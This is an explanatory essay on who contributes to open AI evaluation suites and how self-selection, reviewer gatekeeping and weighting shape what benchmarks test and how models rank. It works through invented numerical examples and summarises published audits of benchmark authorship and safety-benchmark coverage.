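# Who writes open AI evaluations, and how that shapes what they test

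## How volunteers come to write AI evaluations

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, such as whether it can repair a faulty program or whether it gives safe advice to someone with a medical question. Researchers usually publish these tests in bundles, called evaluation suites, and run them together. Many people in the field call such a suite a benchmark. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) follow Raji and colleagues (2021) in defining a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric. The dataset contains questions, with labels that separate desired responses from undesired ones. The metric turns a system's responses into a number, which people can use to rank systems.

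Employees of AI companies and members of university groups write some AI evaluations. Many open suites are written by people who chose to take part, such as programmers who work on a code repository in the evenings or specialists who answer a public call. Some are paid or credited in a publication, and others get nothing. A contributor is anyone, paid or not, who writes, adapts or submits a test item to an open suite. Contributors were not chosen to represent the people who use chatbots, so their knowledge and concerns may shape both what a suite tests and what it counts as a good answer.

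This matters because the scores are used by more than hobbyists. Branford and Kraft list among the users engineers deciding what to change in a model, firms choosing which model to deploy, regulators, and journalists reporting on the state of AI. Governments also run the tests themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with American ones, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) bases its estimate of how capabilities have grown over time partly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that its organizers gathered through an open call. In an appeal on the funding site Manifund, maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public repository of tests that takes volunteer contributions, name CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR among the repository's users.

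The choice of tests can greatly change how capable a model appears. In May 2026 CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which were chosen before CAISI saw any results, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Institutions rather than volunteers chose both sets of tests, but the six-month difference is still large. CAISI's set also included tests whose questions are not public, so part of the gap may come from models having seen public questions during training, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the choice of subjects.

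### One test item, from idea to score

A test item is one question, prompt or task, together with a rule for scoring the response. Its score counts toward a total. The file format of Weval, a platform for community-written tests, has fields for a prompt, an optional ideal answer, a list of points the response should make, a list of things it should avoid, and a weight.

A pharmacist, for example, might notice that her patients ask chatbots what to do about a missed dose of medicine, wonder whether the advice is safe, and decide to write a test.

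Her first decision is the *topic*, which she took from her daily work almost without noticing. A kidney specialist might have thought of dialysis, and a programmer might have thought of neither topic. The coverage of an open suite, meaning which behaviors it tests and in what proportions, starts as many individual decisions like hers.

She then chooses the wording. She could write the question as a patient might ask it, "I forgot my blood pressure tablet yesterday. Should I take two today?" Or she could write, "What is the recommended action after a missed dose of a once-daily antihypertensive?" Both nominally test the same thing, but a chatbot can pass the second by reciting a textbook. To pass the first, it must notice that doubling the dose is a bad idea and advise against it.

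Expertise can also make a task's wording worse. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that domain experts are the people least likely to spell out their assumptions, because they take the context for granted. Our pharmacist may have one particular drug in mind and never name it. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the agent judged whether most of five experienced people in the field, given only the prompt, could reliably produce an answer that the scoring accepts. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 41.5% of the medical ones, but these flags are not confirmed errors. When the researchers compared the agent's findings on one suite of command-line tasks with repairs that the suite's maintainers had made independently, 58% of the findings matched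 under the strict criterion. Because the maintainers had not listed every fault, 58% is a minimum for the share of findings that were correct, but a fair number of the rest could be false alarms.

Then the pharmacist must decide on the *right answer*. An answer key is enough for a multiple-choice question, but free text needs a rubric. Hers has three points: the response tells the user not to take two tablets, tells them to take today's tablet at the usual time, and suggests checking the leaflet or asking a pharmacist if in doubt. A colleague might require the chatbot to ask first which medicine it is. A more cautious colleague might fail any response that doesn't send the user to a doctor. All three could defend their rubrics, but they would give the same response three different marks.

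Two language models will probably do the marking for her, since that is Weval's default. They grade each point on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, applying her rule even to phrases such as "if in doubt" that people read differently.

*Acceptance* is usually up to a reviewer, who may take the item, send it back or turn it down. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) describes a suite for AI in language teaching in which teaching experts write exemplary tasks and templates, language models draft further tasks with their criteria and reference answers, and a separate expert checks the items for pedagogical soundness before release. Language models therefore write much of the suite's wording.

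The last decision is the *weight*, and it comes in two layers. Within the item, the pharmacist thinks that the warning against a double dose matters most, so she gives it weight 3 and the other two points weight 1 each. Suppose a chatbot warns clearly against doubling (1), is vague about today's tablet (0.5) and never mentions the leaflet (0). Its score on the item is

(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.70.

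With equal weights the same response would score 0.50.

The second layer is the item's share of the total, which the suite's organizers normally decide. Suppose the suite has 200 items in five subject areas, with 20 items on health and 100 on coding. If every item counts equally, the missed-dose question makes up 0.5% of the total. If every subject area counts equally, it makes up 1%, and a coding item only 0.2%. CAISI's DeepSeek report used a similar rule, giving each of five domains equal weight and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Such a rule can partly correct for having many contributors who all wrote about coding, but it cannot make up for a subject that nobody wrote about.

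What the public finally sees is one number per model, with the pharmacist's 0.70 somewhere inside it.

### Four routes into a suite

Outsiders reach open suites by several routes, and the routes leave them different amounts of freedom.

The first is a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code repository that the maintainers can accept or refuse. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Inspect Evals grew this way, with organized volunteers mostly converting tests that researchers had already published. Since May 2026, contributors of new tests have instead kept the code in their own repositories and registered it with Inspect Evals, according to the project's *About the Register*.

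In an open call, organizers announce what kind of question they want, people submit questions, and reviewers keep the ones that meet the standard. Humanity's Last Exam came about this way.

At a public red-teaming event, visitors look for an AI system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Organizers keep records of the attempts, which they or other researchers can later turn into test items.

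Finally, some platforms let communities publish their own tests. Weval is one, and Google's data-science site Kaggle opened another in January 2026. Aaron and Risdal (2026) explain in *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* that users write tasks, group them into a benchmark and get a leaderboard of leading models.

A volunteer who converts a published test into code keeps its topic, its wording and usually its answers, so her background can affect little beyond which test she chooses and how carefully she converts it. A visitor at a red-teaming event chooses the words of the attack, but somebody else may define what counts as a success. Someone who writes an evaluation on a publishing platform decides nearly everything about it. Contributors' backgrounds are therefore unlikely to have the same effect across all four routes, and a finding about one route may not apply to another.

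In June, Kang and Wang (2026) reported in *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless* that Kaggle's users had created more than 10,000 tasks. They also announced a tool that lets a coding agent build a working task from a plain-language description. This lowers the technical bar for someone like the pharmacist, though she still has to have the idea and choose to take part.

### Who turns up, who gets in, and what gets used

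Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, so participants differ systematically from those who stay away. Even if pharmacists and programmers were equally likely to volunteer, few pharmacists would contribute to a suite because there are few in the population. Self-selection distorts the mix further when programmers are, say, fifty times more likely to hear about the project and to feel at home in it.

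Separately, organizers and reviewers act as gatekeepers by choosing which contributions to invite, accept and keep. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests from major AI laboratories, credible academic groups and well-known safety organizations. Tests designed entirely by individuals, with no outside publication or adoption, are "generally not accepted" without strong evidence of their worth. Weval's maintainers ask that tests in their public repository stick to civic themes such as human rights, mental health crises and discrimination. Both policies have obvious reasons, but they also influence coverage even before submissions are reviewed.

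Adoption comes later still, when an AI developer or a government decides to run a suite and report the score. Branford and Kraft observe that anyone can contribute a benchmark, but few benchmarks become shared standards. In their audit, Wang and colleagues measured adoption using the headline results that five AI developers had published with new models. They listed a benchmark as a frontier test only if at least two of the five had cited it.

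Suppose no widely reported score includes a question about missed doses. Perhaps no pharmacist volunteered, or one did and a reviewer rejected her question because she had not published it elsewhere. Or the question may have been in a public suite for a year without any developer running it. The published scores would look the same in all three cases, but the first calls for recruiting pharmacists, the second for changing the review rules, and the third for persuading developers to run the question. An audit that counts the topics in a finished suite can't, alone, establish why something is missing.

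Self-selection and gatekeeping are hard to tell apart in one case, because people read the rules before they apply. A pharmacist who learns that a repository rarely takes unpublished work may never submit, and her absence will then look like self-selection even though a gatekeeping rule caused it.

### Three things that differ between contributors

Even where volunteers have clearly selected themselves, the trait that matters could be demographics, incentives or expertise. Demographics are characteristics such as age, gender, country and first language. Incentives are what a person gets out of contributing, whether money, authorship, practice, reputation or the satisfaction of fixing something that annoyed them. Expertise is what the person knows how to judge. The evidence often doesn't separate the three, because they occur together in practice. For example, an open call that offers authorship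 for very hard science questions will attract people with advanced degrees who value authorship, and they will not be spread evenly over countries or age groups.

An example from the Collective Intelligence Project, the organization behind Weval, raises the same problem. *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* imagines a doctor in Mumbai who tells a chatbot about a well-nourished patient with joint pain, fatigue and hair loss. The chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections linked to poor sanitation, and the doctor wonders why it passed over autoimmune disease. She can see the mistake because of her medical training, but she came across it because she practices in India. A cardiologist in Boston might have only the training, and a patient in Mumbai only the local experience. Finding out which of the two a suite lacks would require comparing doctors in different places, or doctors with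 other residents of the same place, while keeping the reward the same.

How to repair a suite depends on why questions are missing. If it lacks questions about missed doses of medication because contributors are young and healthy, recruiting older people should help. If the organizers reward only questions that current models get wrong, older recruits may write the same kind of puzzle as everyone else. If nobody involved knows the correct advice, a more varied group of laypeople could produce more medical questions with worse answer keys.

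### Writing tests, rating answers and supplying training data

There are few direct studies of volunteers who write tests, and much of the available evidence is about people in two related jobs, rating and supplying training data. Raters judge responses or label items that somebody else wrote, and data suppliers write or label material that a model learns from. Test authors, by contrast, decide what to ask and what counts as a pass.

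If a study found that raters of different ages disagree about whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe, it would be reasonable to expect evaluation writers of different ages to write somewhat different rubrics. The study wouldn't show which topics they would choose, because raters don't choose topics. Paid raters also often work under close instruction. Branford and Kraft, drawing on research by Miceli and Posada, argue that strict criteria and supervision make annotators' labels more likely to reflect the client's views than their own. If so, evidence from such raters could understate how much background matters for a volunteer who chooses her own question.

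An eccentric item also matters more in an evaluation than in training data. One training example among many thousands barely changes a model, and a developer can dilute an eccentric one by adding more examples. In a suite of 200 equally weighted items, one eccentric item changes every model's score by up to half a percentage point each time someone runs the suite, until a maintainer removes it.

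## A simple model of how self-selection changes a test suite

The number of items a suite holds on a topic depends on how many people could write them, how many of those people take part, what they choose to write about, and what reviewers let through. As a formula:

items on a topic = sum over groups of (group size × participation rate × share of effort on that topic × acceptance rate)

A group is any set of people who behave roughly alike, such as pharmacists or security engineers. The participation rate is the fraction of the group that contributes, and the share of effort is the fraction of its items that are about the topic. Self-selection works through the participation rate and gatekeeping through the acceptance rate. In this simplest version, every contributor writes one item. Because the terms multiply, a group adds no items on a topic if any term is zero.

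### Why some groups take part more than others

Economists met a similar puzzle in open-source software, where skilled programmers give away work they could sell. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, assume that a programmer joins a project only if she expects a net benefit, counting both immediate and delayed rewards. She mainly gives up time she could have spent on paid work, research or a degree. But she may need the software herself, in which case fixing a bug is part of her job, and she may enjoy the project more than the work her employer wants done. Later, the work may bring job offers or the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole call these two delayed rewards the "signaling incentive". They expect it to be stronger when the right audience can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals talent.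 Pay is also a benefit, and it should matter most to people who would get little else out of taking part.

A security engineer who writes a test of whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack can probably use it at work, and her future employers may well read the repository it appears in. A pharmacist who writes a test of advice about missed doses gets much less out of it, since few pharmacies consider code contributions when hiring. Security engineers and pharmacists might therefore contribute tests at very different rates even if they care equally about chatbot safety.

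The signaling incentive can also reinforce itself. Programmers who want an audience prefer projects that other programmers will look at, so a project may succeed or fail depending on what people expect of it. If the same holds for evaluations, a suite that security engineers started will offer a better audience to other security engineers than to pharmacists, so its early makeup could last for years.

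Lerner and Tirole built this account from economic theory and case studies of four software projects, but did not test it statistically. They also report a count of nearly 13,000 open-source contributors, in which more than three-quarters had contributed only once and the top tenth had written 72% of the code. If contributions to evaluation suites are similarly uneven, the formula needs another term for items per person, and the tastes of a few prolific authors could matter more than any group average.

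### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A million people might contribute to an open safety suite, and 20,000 of them are security engineers. Of the engineers, 1% join, compared with 0.005% of everyone else. The suite covers two topics, misuse, where someone uses a chatbot to do harm, and everyday harm, such as bad advice to an ordinary user. Misuse is the topic of 90% of the engineers' items and 20% of everyone else's. Reviewers accept 60% of misuse items and 30% of everyday-harm items, perhaps because misuse items look more technical and are easier to score.

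| | Engineers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Contributors, one item each | 200 | 49 | 249 |
| Misuse items submitted | 180 | 9.8 | 189.8 |
| Everyday-harm items submitted | 20 | 39.2 | 59.2 |
| Misuse items accepted | 108 | 5.9 | 113.9 |
| Everyday-harm items accepted | 6 | 11.8 | 17.8 |

In this example, misuse would make up 21% of submissions if all million people were equally likely to contribute. Self-selection raises its share to 76% of submissions, and the reviewers raise it to about 87% in the finished suite. These percentages are averages.

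Self-selection has a larger effect than reviewer preference in this example only because of the numbers chosen. The difference in participation rates multiplies the ratio of misuse items to everyday-harm items by about 12. Reviewers who accept misuse items at twice the rate of other items double that ratio, from about 3.2 to about 6.4. Reviewers who preferred misuse items strongly enough could change the ratio as much as self-selection does.

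More volunteers will not correct a skewed mix of submissions if they come from the same places. Doubling every participation rate gives 498 submissions instead of 249, but the shares stay the same. Survey researchers call a version of this problem the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 but no random selection, and its estimates were off by 37% on average. The smaller survey had a median sample of 2,700 and a more careful design, and its estimates were off by 14% on average.

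Recruiting outsiders specifically helps, but how many are needed depends on the review rules. With 200 engineers and the same reviewers, the suite would need about 850 outsiders, instead of 49, to have equal numbers of accepted items on the two topics. If reviewers accepted items on both topics at the same rate, about 267 would be enough.

This model can't show what share of the tests should cover misuse. If everyone took part at the same rate, 21% of submissions would test misuse. There is a decent case for a higher share, since a single cyberattack can hurt a great many people. But the 87% resulted from who happened to join and what the reviewers liked, not from anyone making that case.

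### When the mix changes the ranking

Suppose AI model A scores 90 on misuse and 60 on everyday harm, while model B scores 80 and 85. On the suite above, where every item counts equally, A leads by about 86 to 81. If the two topics counted equally, B would lead by 82.5 to 75.

A is 10 points better on misuse and B is 25 points better on everyday harm, so they tie when misuse makes up 25 / (10 + 25), or about 71%, of the suite, and A leads only above that share. Persuading the reviewers to treat both topics alike would not change the winner, because misuse would still make up 76% of the suite and A would still lead by about 83 to 81. Equal participation would change the winner even if the reviewers kept their preference, because misuse would fall to about 35% and B would lead by about 83 to 71.

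A reversal like this can happen only if each model is better at one of the topics. If A were ahead on both, it would rank first under any mix. How much the mix matters in practice therefore depends on how often real models have different strengths.

Early evidence suggested that they often do. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models by their scores on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a suite for language understanding. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so their scores may have been close, which makes reversals easy. But the paper found something similar with 32 image models on a suite of 19 tasks, where ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tasks about the structure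 of a scene each produced a different winner.

Dehghani and colleagues also describe what they call community bias. Reviewers of scientific papers ask for results on the established benchmarks, so researchers use those benchmarks whether or not they suit the question. One of these benchmarks, GLUE, had eight tasks, seven of which required a model to relate two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues think this favored Transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, over designs that might have done well on other equally reasonable tasks.

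Researchers chose the tasks in those suites, but on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots, visitors write the prompts and vote for the better of two answers. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes by topic. About 30% concerned programming and software, which they took as a sign that developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. They inferred this from the prompts, not from a survey of users. A question about how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times with small changes in wording.

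The rankings varied a good deal by topic. A model called minimax-m1 came 19th overall and first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. This is the closest real case to the invented example, but LMArena's visitors also decide which answer wins, so their tastes affect the scoring as well as the coverage.

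In *Who Defines "Best"?*, the prompts differ from topic to topic in difficulty as well as subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the topic mix. It drew sets of 1,000 questions from one large pool, using different methods to choose them. One method copied the subject mix of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Across four methods, the average model's accuracy in English varied by 3.4 percentage points. That would be enough to reorder models with close scores, but not to make a weak model score like a strong one. The paper also compared 15 models on science and then on art and sports, and 29.5% of the pairs of models switched order.

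Other experiments change the weights but keep the questions the same. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied 10,000 random sets of weights to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models. The top model changed in 38% of the trials, and in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. In *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, 65% of 304 models moved ten or more places in the ranking when the researchers shifted weight between general, professional and reasoning abilities.

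Scores on those two leaderboards are so close that a model can drop many places by losing a fraction of a point. Rankings in some recent suites have been much steadier. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, GPT-5.4 came first under every weighting that the researchers tried, and no model moved by more than one place. *NFTBench* (2026), a November test of agents on tasks involving digital tokens, had the same top three under three weightings, though one model fell from fourth to sixth. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how urgent a medical case is, falls in between. Leaving out one source of questions moved models by up to five places and changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points, but the best and worst models kept their positions.

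Correlation between topics explains much of the difference. If the models that do well on one topic also do well on another, it hardly matters which of the two a suite covers. Sha and Zhao found an average correlation of 0.95 between the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, so a suite that included physics but left out chemistry would rank models in nearly the same order as one that included both. It is an open question whether misuse and everyday harm are as closely correlated, since a model could refuse every request from a hacker and still give a patient bad advice about her tablets.

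Researchers can reweight only the items they have, so a suite's rankings may hold steady under every weighting and still differ from those of a suite that included a topic nobody wrote items for. A lopsided mix of topics probably won't move an unusually strong model out of first place, but it could easily change the order of models with similar overall ability. People are most likely to consult a leaderboard when they are comparing models that close.

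### Averages and discoveries

People use test suites to compute averages, but they also write tests to find out whether a particular flaw exists. A small minority can be enough for that.

Suppose each outsider in the invented example has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw and writing an item about it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 49 does so is

1 − 0.95^49 ≈ 92%.

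With only 5 outsiders, the chance would be 23%. If the engineers' work never brings them near the flaw, each engineer's chance is close to zero, so even 200 of them may add very little.

The item is one of about 132 in the suite, so a model that fails it loses less than 0.8 points. There are enough outsiders to find most flaws of this kind, but too few for their items to change the total score much. A developer will learn about the flaw by reading the failed items, but it won't be visible to a customer who reads only the leaderboard.

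If reviewers accept each item about the flaw with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets into the suite falls from 92% to about 52%.

Researchers have used this formula for decades to plan tests of software with users. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies in which people tried out or inspected an interface. They wrote it as

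problems found = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

where N is the total number of problems, i is the number of testers, and λ is the chance that one tester finds an average problem. The fit was very good, with λ averaging 0.31. It also rose steeply with expertise. In an inspection of a telephone banking system, one person without special training found 22% of the known problems on average. A usability specialist found 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of interface found 60%. These rates are far above the invented 5%, but a telephone banking menu offers far fewer places for a problem to hide than a chatbot does.

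The formula probably overestimates how many flaws volunteers will find, for two reasons. It assumes that people find flaws independently, but 49 outsiders who all heard about the project from the same newsletter may miss the same ones. It also uses one average chance of discovery for every flaw. If each person has a 9.9% chance of finding each flaw in one half and a 0.1% chance for each flaw in the other half, the average is still 5%. But 49 people will find about 99% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half, or 52% overall instead of the 92% the formula predicts. Hard-to-find problems are common. In one of the studies that Nielsen and Landauer used, 15 people tried out a set of office programs and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person.

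### Reweighting and its costs

If organizers can't recruit more outsiders, they can give the outsiders' topics more weight. Survey researchers routinely do this when a sample has too few people from some group, and have done it with a survey of Wikipedia editors. The invented suite has 114 misuse items and 18 everyday-harm items after rounding, so each everyday-harm item would need about 6.3 times the weight of a misuse item for the two topics to count equally. With those weights, Model B would have the highest score.

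The cost is precision, because half of the total now depends on 18 items. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for this loss in 1965:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The result is roughly the size of an equally weighted sample with the same precision, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains. Here it is 228² / 836, or about 62. The organizers' 132 items give only about as much precision as 62 equally weighted ones, and the random error in each score grows by almost half. This is a rule of thumb, and *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* points out that unequal weights can be efficient when some groups vary much more than others.

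If the items are scored pass or fail, B passes about 15 of the 18 everyday-harm items and A passes about 11. The new ranking therefore depends on four or five questions. Each is now worth 2.8 points, so a mistake in one answer key can change a score by over three times as much as before.

Reweighting still can't supply a missing topic. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, formalizes this as the condition that everyone in the target population must have had some chance of being in the sample.

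Reweighting also can't help if the items on a topic represent that topic poorly. Engineers wrote about a third of the accepted everyday-harm items in the example, although they are 2% of the population. Their idea of everyday harm might be a chatbot that gives careless advice about passwords. Multiplying those items by 6.3 makes passwords count for more but doesn't add any items about medicines. The outsiders' items have the same weakness, because the 49 people who volunteered may not resemble the 980,000 who could have.

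Surveys suggest that this problem is serious. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) compared samples of people chosen at random with samples recruited in other ways. The people recruited in other ways were less healthy and used more health services. Weighting by standard demographics narrowed the gaps, but 36% of the differences from one random sample and 50% of the differences from another remained statistically significant. A suite's organizers usually know less about their contributors than these survey companies knew about their respondents, so they would have less to base weights on.

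## Audits of who wrote published evaluations

Organizers can reweight a suite by its authors' backgrounds only if someone recorded them, and usually no one did. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, looked for such records in the papers behind 30 benchmarks that test question answering and reading comprehension. They chose the 20 most cited benchmarks with active leaderboards and the ten others that appeared most often in reports on leading language models. The first author and an outside reader each coded every paper with the same questionnaire. Their agreement was good, at 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

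People wrote or labeled material for 29 of the 30 benchmarks. Seventeen of those 29 papers contain no demographic information about these people, and none of the 29 gives their age, gender or ethnicity. Four papers name a country or region, always the United States, Canada or North America. Half of the benchmarks used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so many of the people left undescribed were paid workers rather than volunteers. Kraft and colleagues used two sentences to describe their own coders, who were between 25 and 60, came from five countries and were about one-third women.

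The researchers who ran these projects are easier to trace because papers list their employers. Thirteen of the 30 papers had at least one author from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, and eight had at least one from the University of Washington, also in Seattle. The two groups probably overlap, since many people at the institute also hold university posts.

### Skewed questions and their possible causes

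Kraft and her coauthors also examined the questions in 20 of the datasets. They matched the people and places in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and looked up each one's gender, occupation, religion and location. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States made up 56% of the place names and the United Kingdom 9%. In CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

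Some of the skew comes from the source material rather than the authors' backgrounds. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so the people who labeled them did not choose the topics. DROP, another benchmark in the sample, drew on summaries of American football games, so its questions would mostly concern men whoever wrote them. The authors' backgrounds are more likely to explain the skew in CommonsenseQA, because its writers could have made the person washing clothes or carving a sculpture either a man or a woman.

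The most even gender ratios were in WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two other tests of common sense. WinoGrande's creators had checked models trained on their data for gender bias. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that a deliberate check may help, whoever the authors are. So few papers described their annotators that Kraft and colleagues could not test statistically whether a team's makeup caused the skew in its questions.

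### Authors by employer and country

Volunteers do little of the published work on AI safety tests. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half of the datasets were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them. Far fewer came from crowdworkers or entrants in online competitions. Language models generated all the content of 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023.

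Of the 144 datasets, 48% had only authors from universities or nonprofits, 31% had authors from both industry and academia, and 21% had only authors from companies. Stanford and the Allen Institute each contributed to 15 datasets, Berkeley to 14, and Meta and the University of Washington to 13 each. Of the 156 organizations, 101 contributed to only one dataset.

Röttger and colleagues began their review with 44 datasets they knew about, added 51 more after asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and found the last 49 by following references. They could easily have missed a team that publishes in Korean and doesn't use either site, so their figure of 78.5% for English-only datasets may be somewhat too high.

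Company employees are more prominent among the people who write the tests that AI developers advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Of the people who wrote those benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. People listed as independent made up 0.7% of all authors, although a volunteer with a day job at a university or company would appear under that employer.

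The best count by country comes from *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025). The researchers started with a public registry of 248 benchmarks and kept the 134 with an open paper, code and data. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the output. However, the researchers got the affiliations by prompting a language model with each author's name and the paper's title and year. If a model's training data has nothing about an author, it may well name a famous institution in a large country.

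Cebrian and colleagues also scored institutions by the citations and GitHub stars of their benchmarks, and found that the top three held nearly half of the total. They put the leading institution's share at 31%, but report a concentration index (the sum of all the squared shares) of 0.042. A 31% share alone would contribute 0.096, so at least one of the two figures is wrong and the result needs checking. The country count doesn't depend on this calculation.

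None of these studies counts authors by gender, and an author's affiliation is a poor guide to their demographics or values. Readers can't tell from "Stanford" where a researcher grew up or which languages she speaks, and two people in the same laboratory may disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse a question about drugs. Affiliation is a better guide to incentives, because company employees and doctoral students are rewarded for different things. It is also a rough guide to expertise, but only when it includes a department.

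### What safety tests cover

Other audits have examined the tests themselves rather than their authors. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them using a risk-management grid that separates risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. The review put 170 of the benchmarks, or 81%, in the group that tests only known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of prompts that have already got past a model's safeguards. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of risks that researchers expect but don't yet understand well. Five cover problems that other parts of machine learning had documented but safety testers had neglected, and only two are designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen.

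The 81% figure is weak evidence that benchmark authors are narrow-minded. Nobody can write a question about a danger no one has thought of, so a suite of prewritten questions will nearly always fall into the first group. Fixed prompts are also cheap to rerun and give every model the same test. Stronger evidence is that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks include a statement of which risks they leave out, although adding one would have taken only a paragraph.

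In 166 of the reviewed benchmarks, or 79%, the main result is a pass-or-fail rate, so a crude insult can count against a model as much as instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and Yu and colleagues found a principled reason for the grades in only 14 of those. In the other 22, the benchmark authors relied on their own judgment, used labels from a language model or gave no reason. Pass-or-fail scoring is easier to automate, which may explain its popularity better than any shared belief that all harms are equal.

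Yu and colleagues also show that the mix of requests in a test can be far from what users ask for. They estimate how often a model would comply with harmful requests in real use by multiplying the share of such requests it fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain them. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, but sexual requests were over 100 times as common in a large collection of real chats. By this estimate, the model would comply with a sexual request about once in every 110 queries and with a self-harm request about once in every 90,000. (The paper's table gives a lower rate for sexual content, apparently because two results were swapped.) Equal refusal rates can therefore mean very different amounts of exposure, though self-harm is no less important a topic for being rarer,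 since one bad answer there could lead to a death.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, of which 165 (85%) were only in English. The share in *SafetyPrompts* was similar, at 78.5%, and all but one of the 30 question-answering benchmarks were also only in English. The two safety samples probably share many benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

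An English-only test doesn't necessarily come from an English-speaking country. China is among the top three producers in the count by country, yet only 10 of the 144 datasets in *SafetyPrompts* are exclusively in Chinese. Many researchers in China presumably write their tests in English to reach the largest audience. This would be the signaling incentive that Lerner and Tirole describe in their account of open source, and recruiting more authors from other countries would not remove it.

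The catalogue also records how each test defines its scores, which shows where authors disagree. Three benchmarks report a "safety score", but one measures whether the model withholds forbidden information, another whether it is safe for a particular user, and the third how it handles medical requests, with some requests counting more than others. Some tests raise a model's score for refusing harmful requests, while others lower it for refusing harmless ones, so a very cautious chatbot would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Solanke lists 137 of the 195 code repositories as stale, so many of these scoring choices are likely to stay as their first authors left them.

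Changes in topic over time are also hard to attribute to changes in who wrote the evaluations. According to Röttger and colleagues, 14 of the 25 safety datasets published between 2018 and 2021 were about social bias, and 13 of those covered gender. General safety tests became prominent in 2022, when Anthropic and Meta released several. From August 2023, researchers published 13 datasets designed to get past the safeguards of models trained to be safe. Company researchers may have brought different concerns. But the models had also changed, from programs that completed sentences to assistants that followed instructions, and tests of safeguards weren't needed until models had them.

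The effort needed to write test items also affects which topics get tested. About half of the bias datasets use templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills. One of them, HolisticBias, combined 26 templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. A few people can therefore produce an enormous number of items in a few weeks if the topic suits templates. The pharmacist's question about a missed dose doesn't suit them, because the right answer changes with the medicine.

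### Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals has published more detail than most open collections on how its organizers and volunteers divide the work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the London organization Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute created it in 2024 as a set of examples for UK AISI's testing software. UK AISI funded development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers, according to a paper by Abbas and colleagues.

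The volunteers work in five-week cohorts, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. After an onboarding week, they write a plan for converting a published test, covering its scope, scoring and checks. The manager and another volunteer review the plan and later the code.

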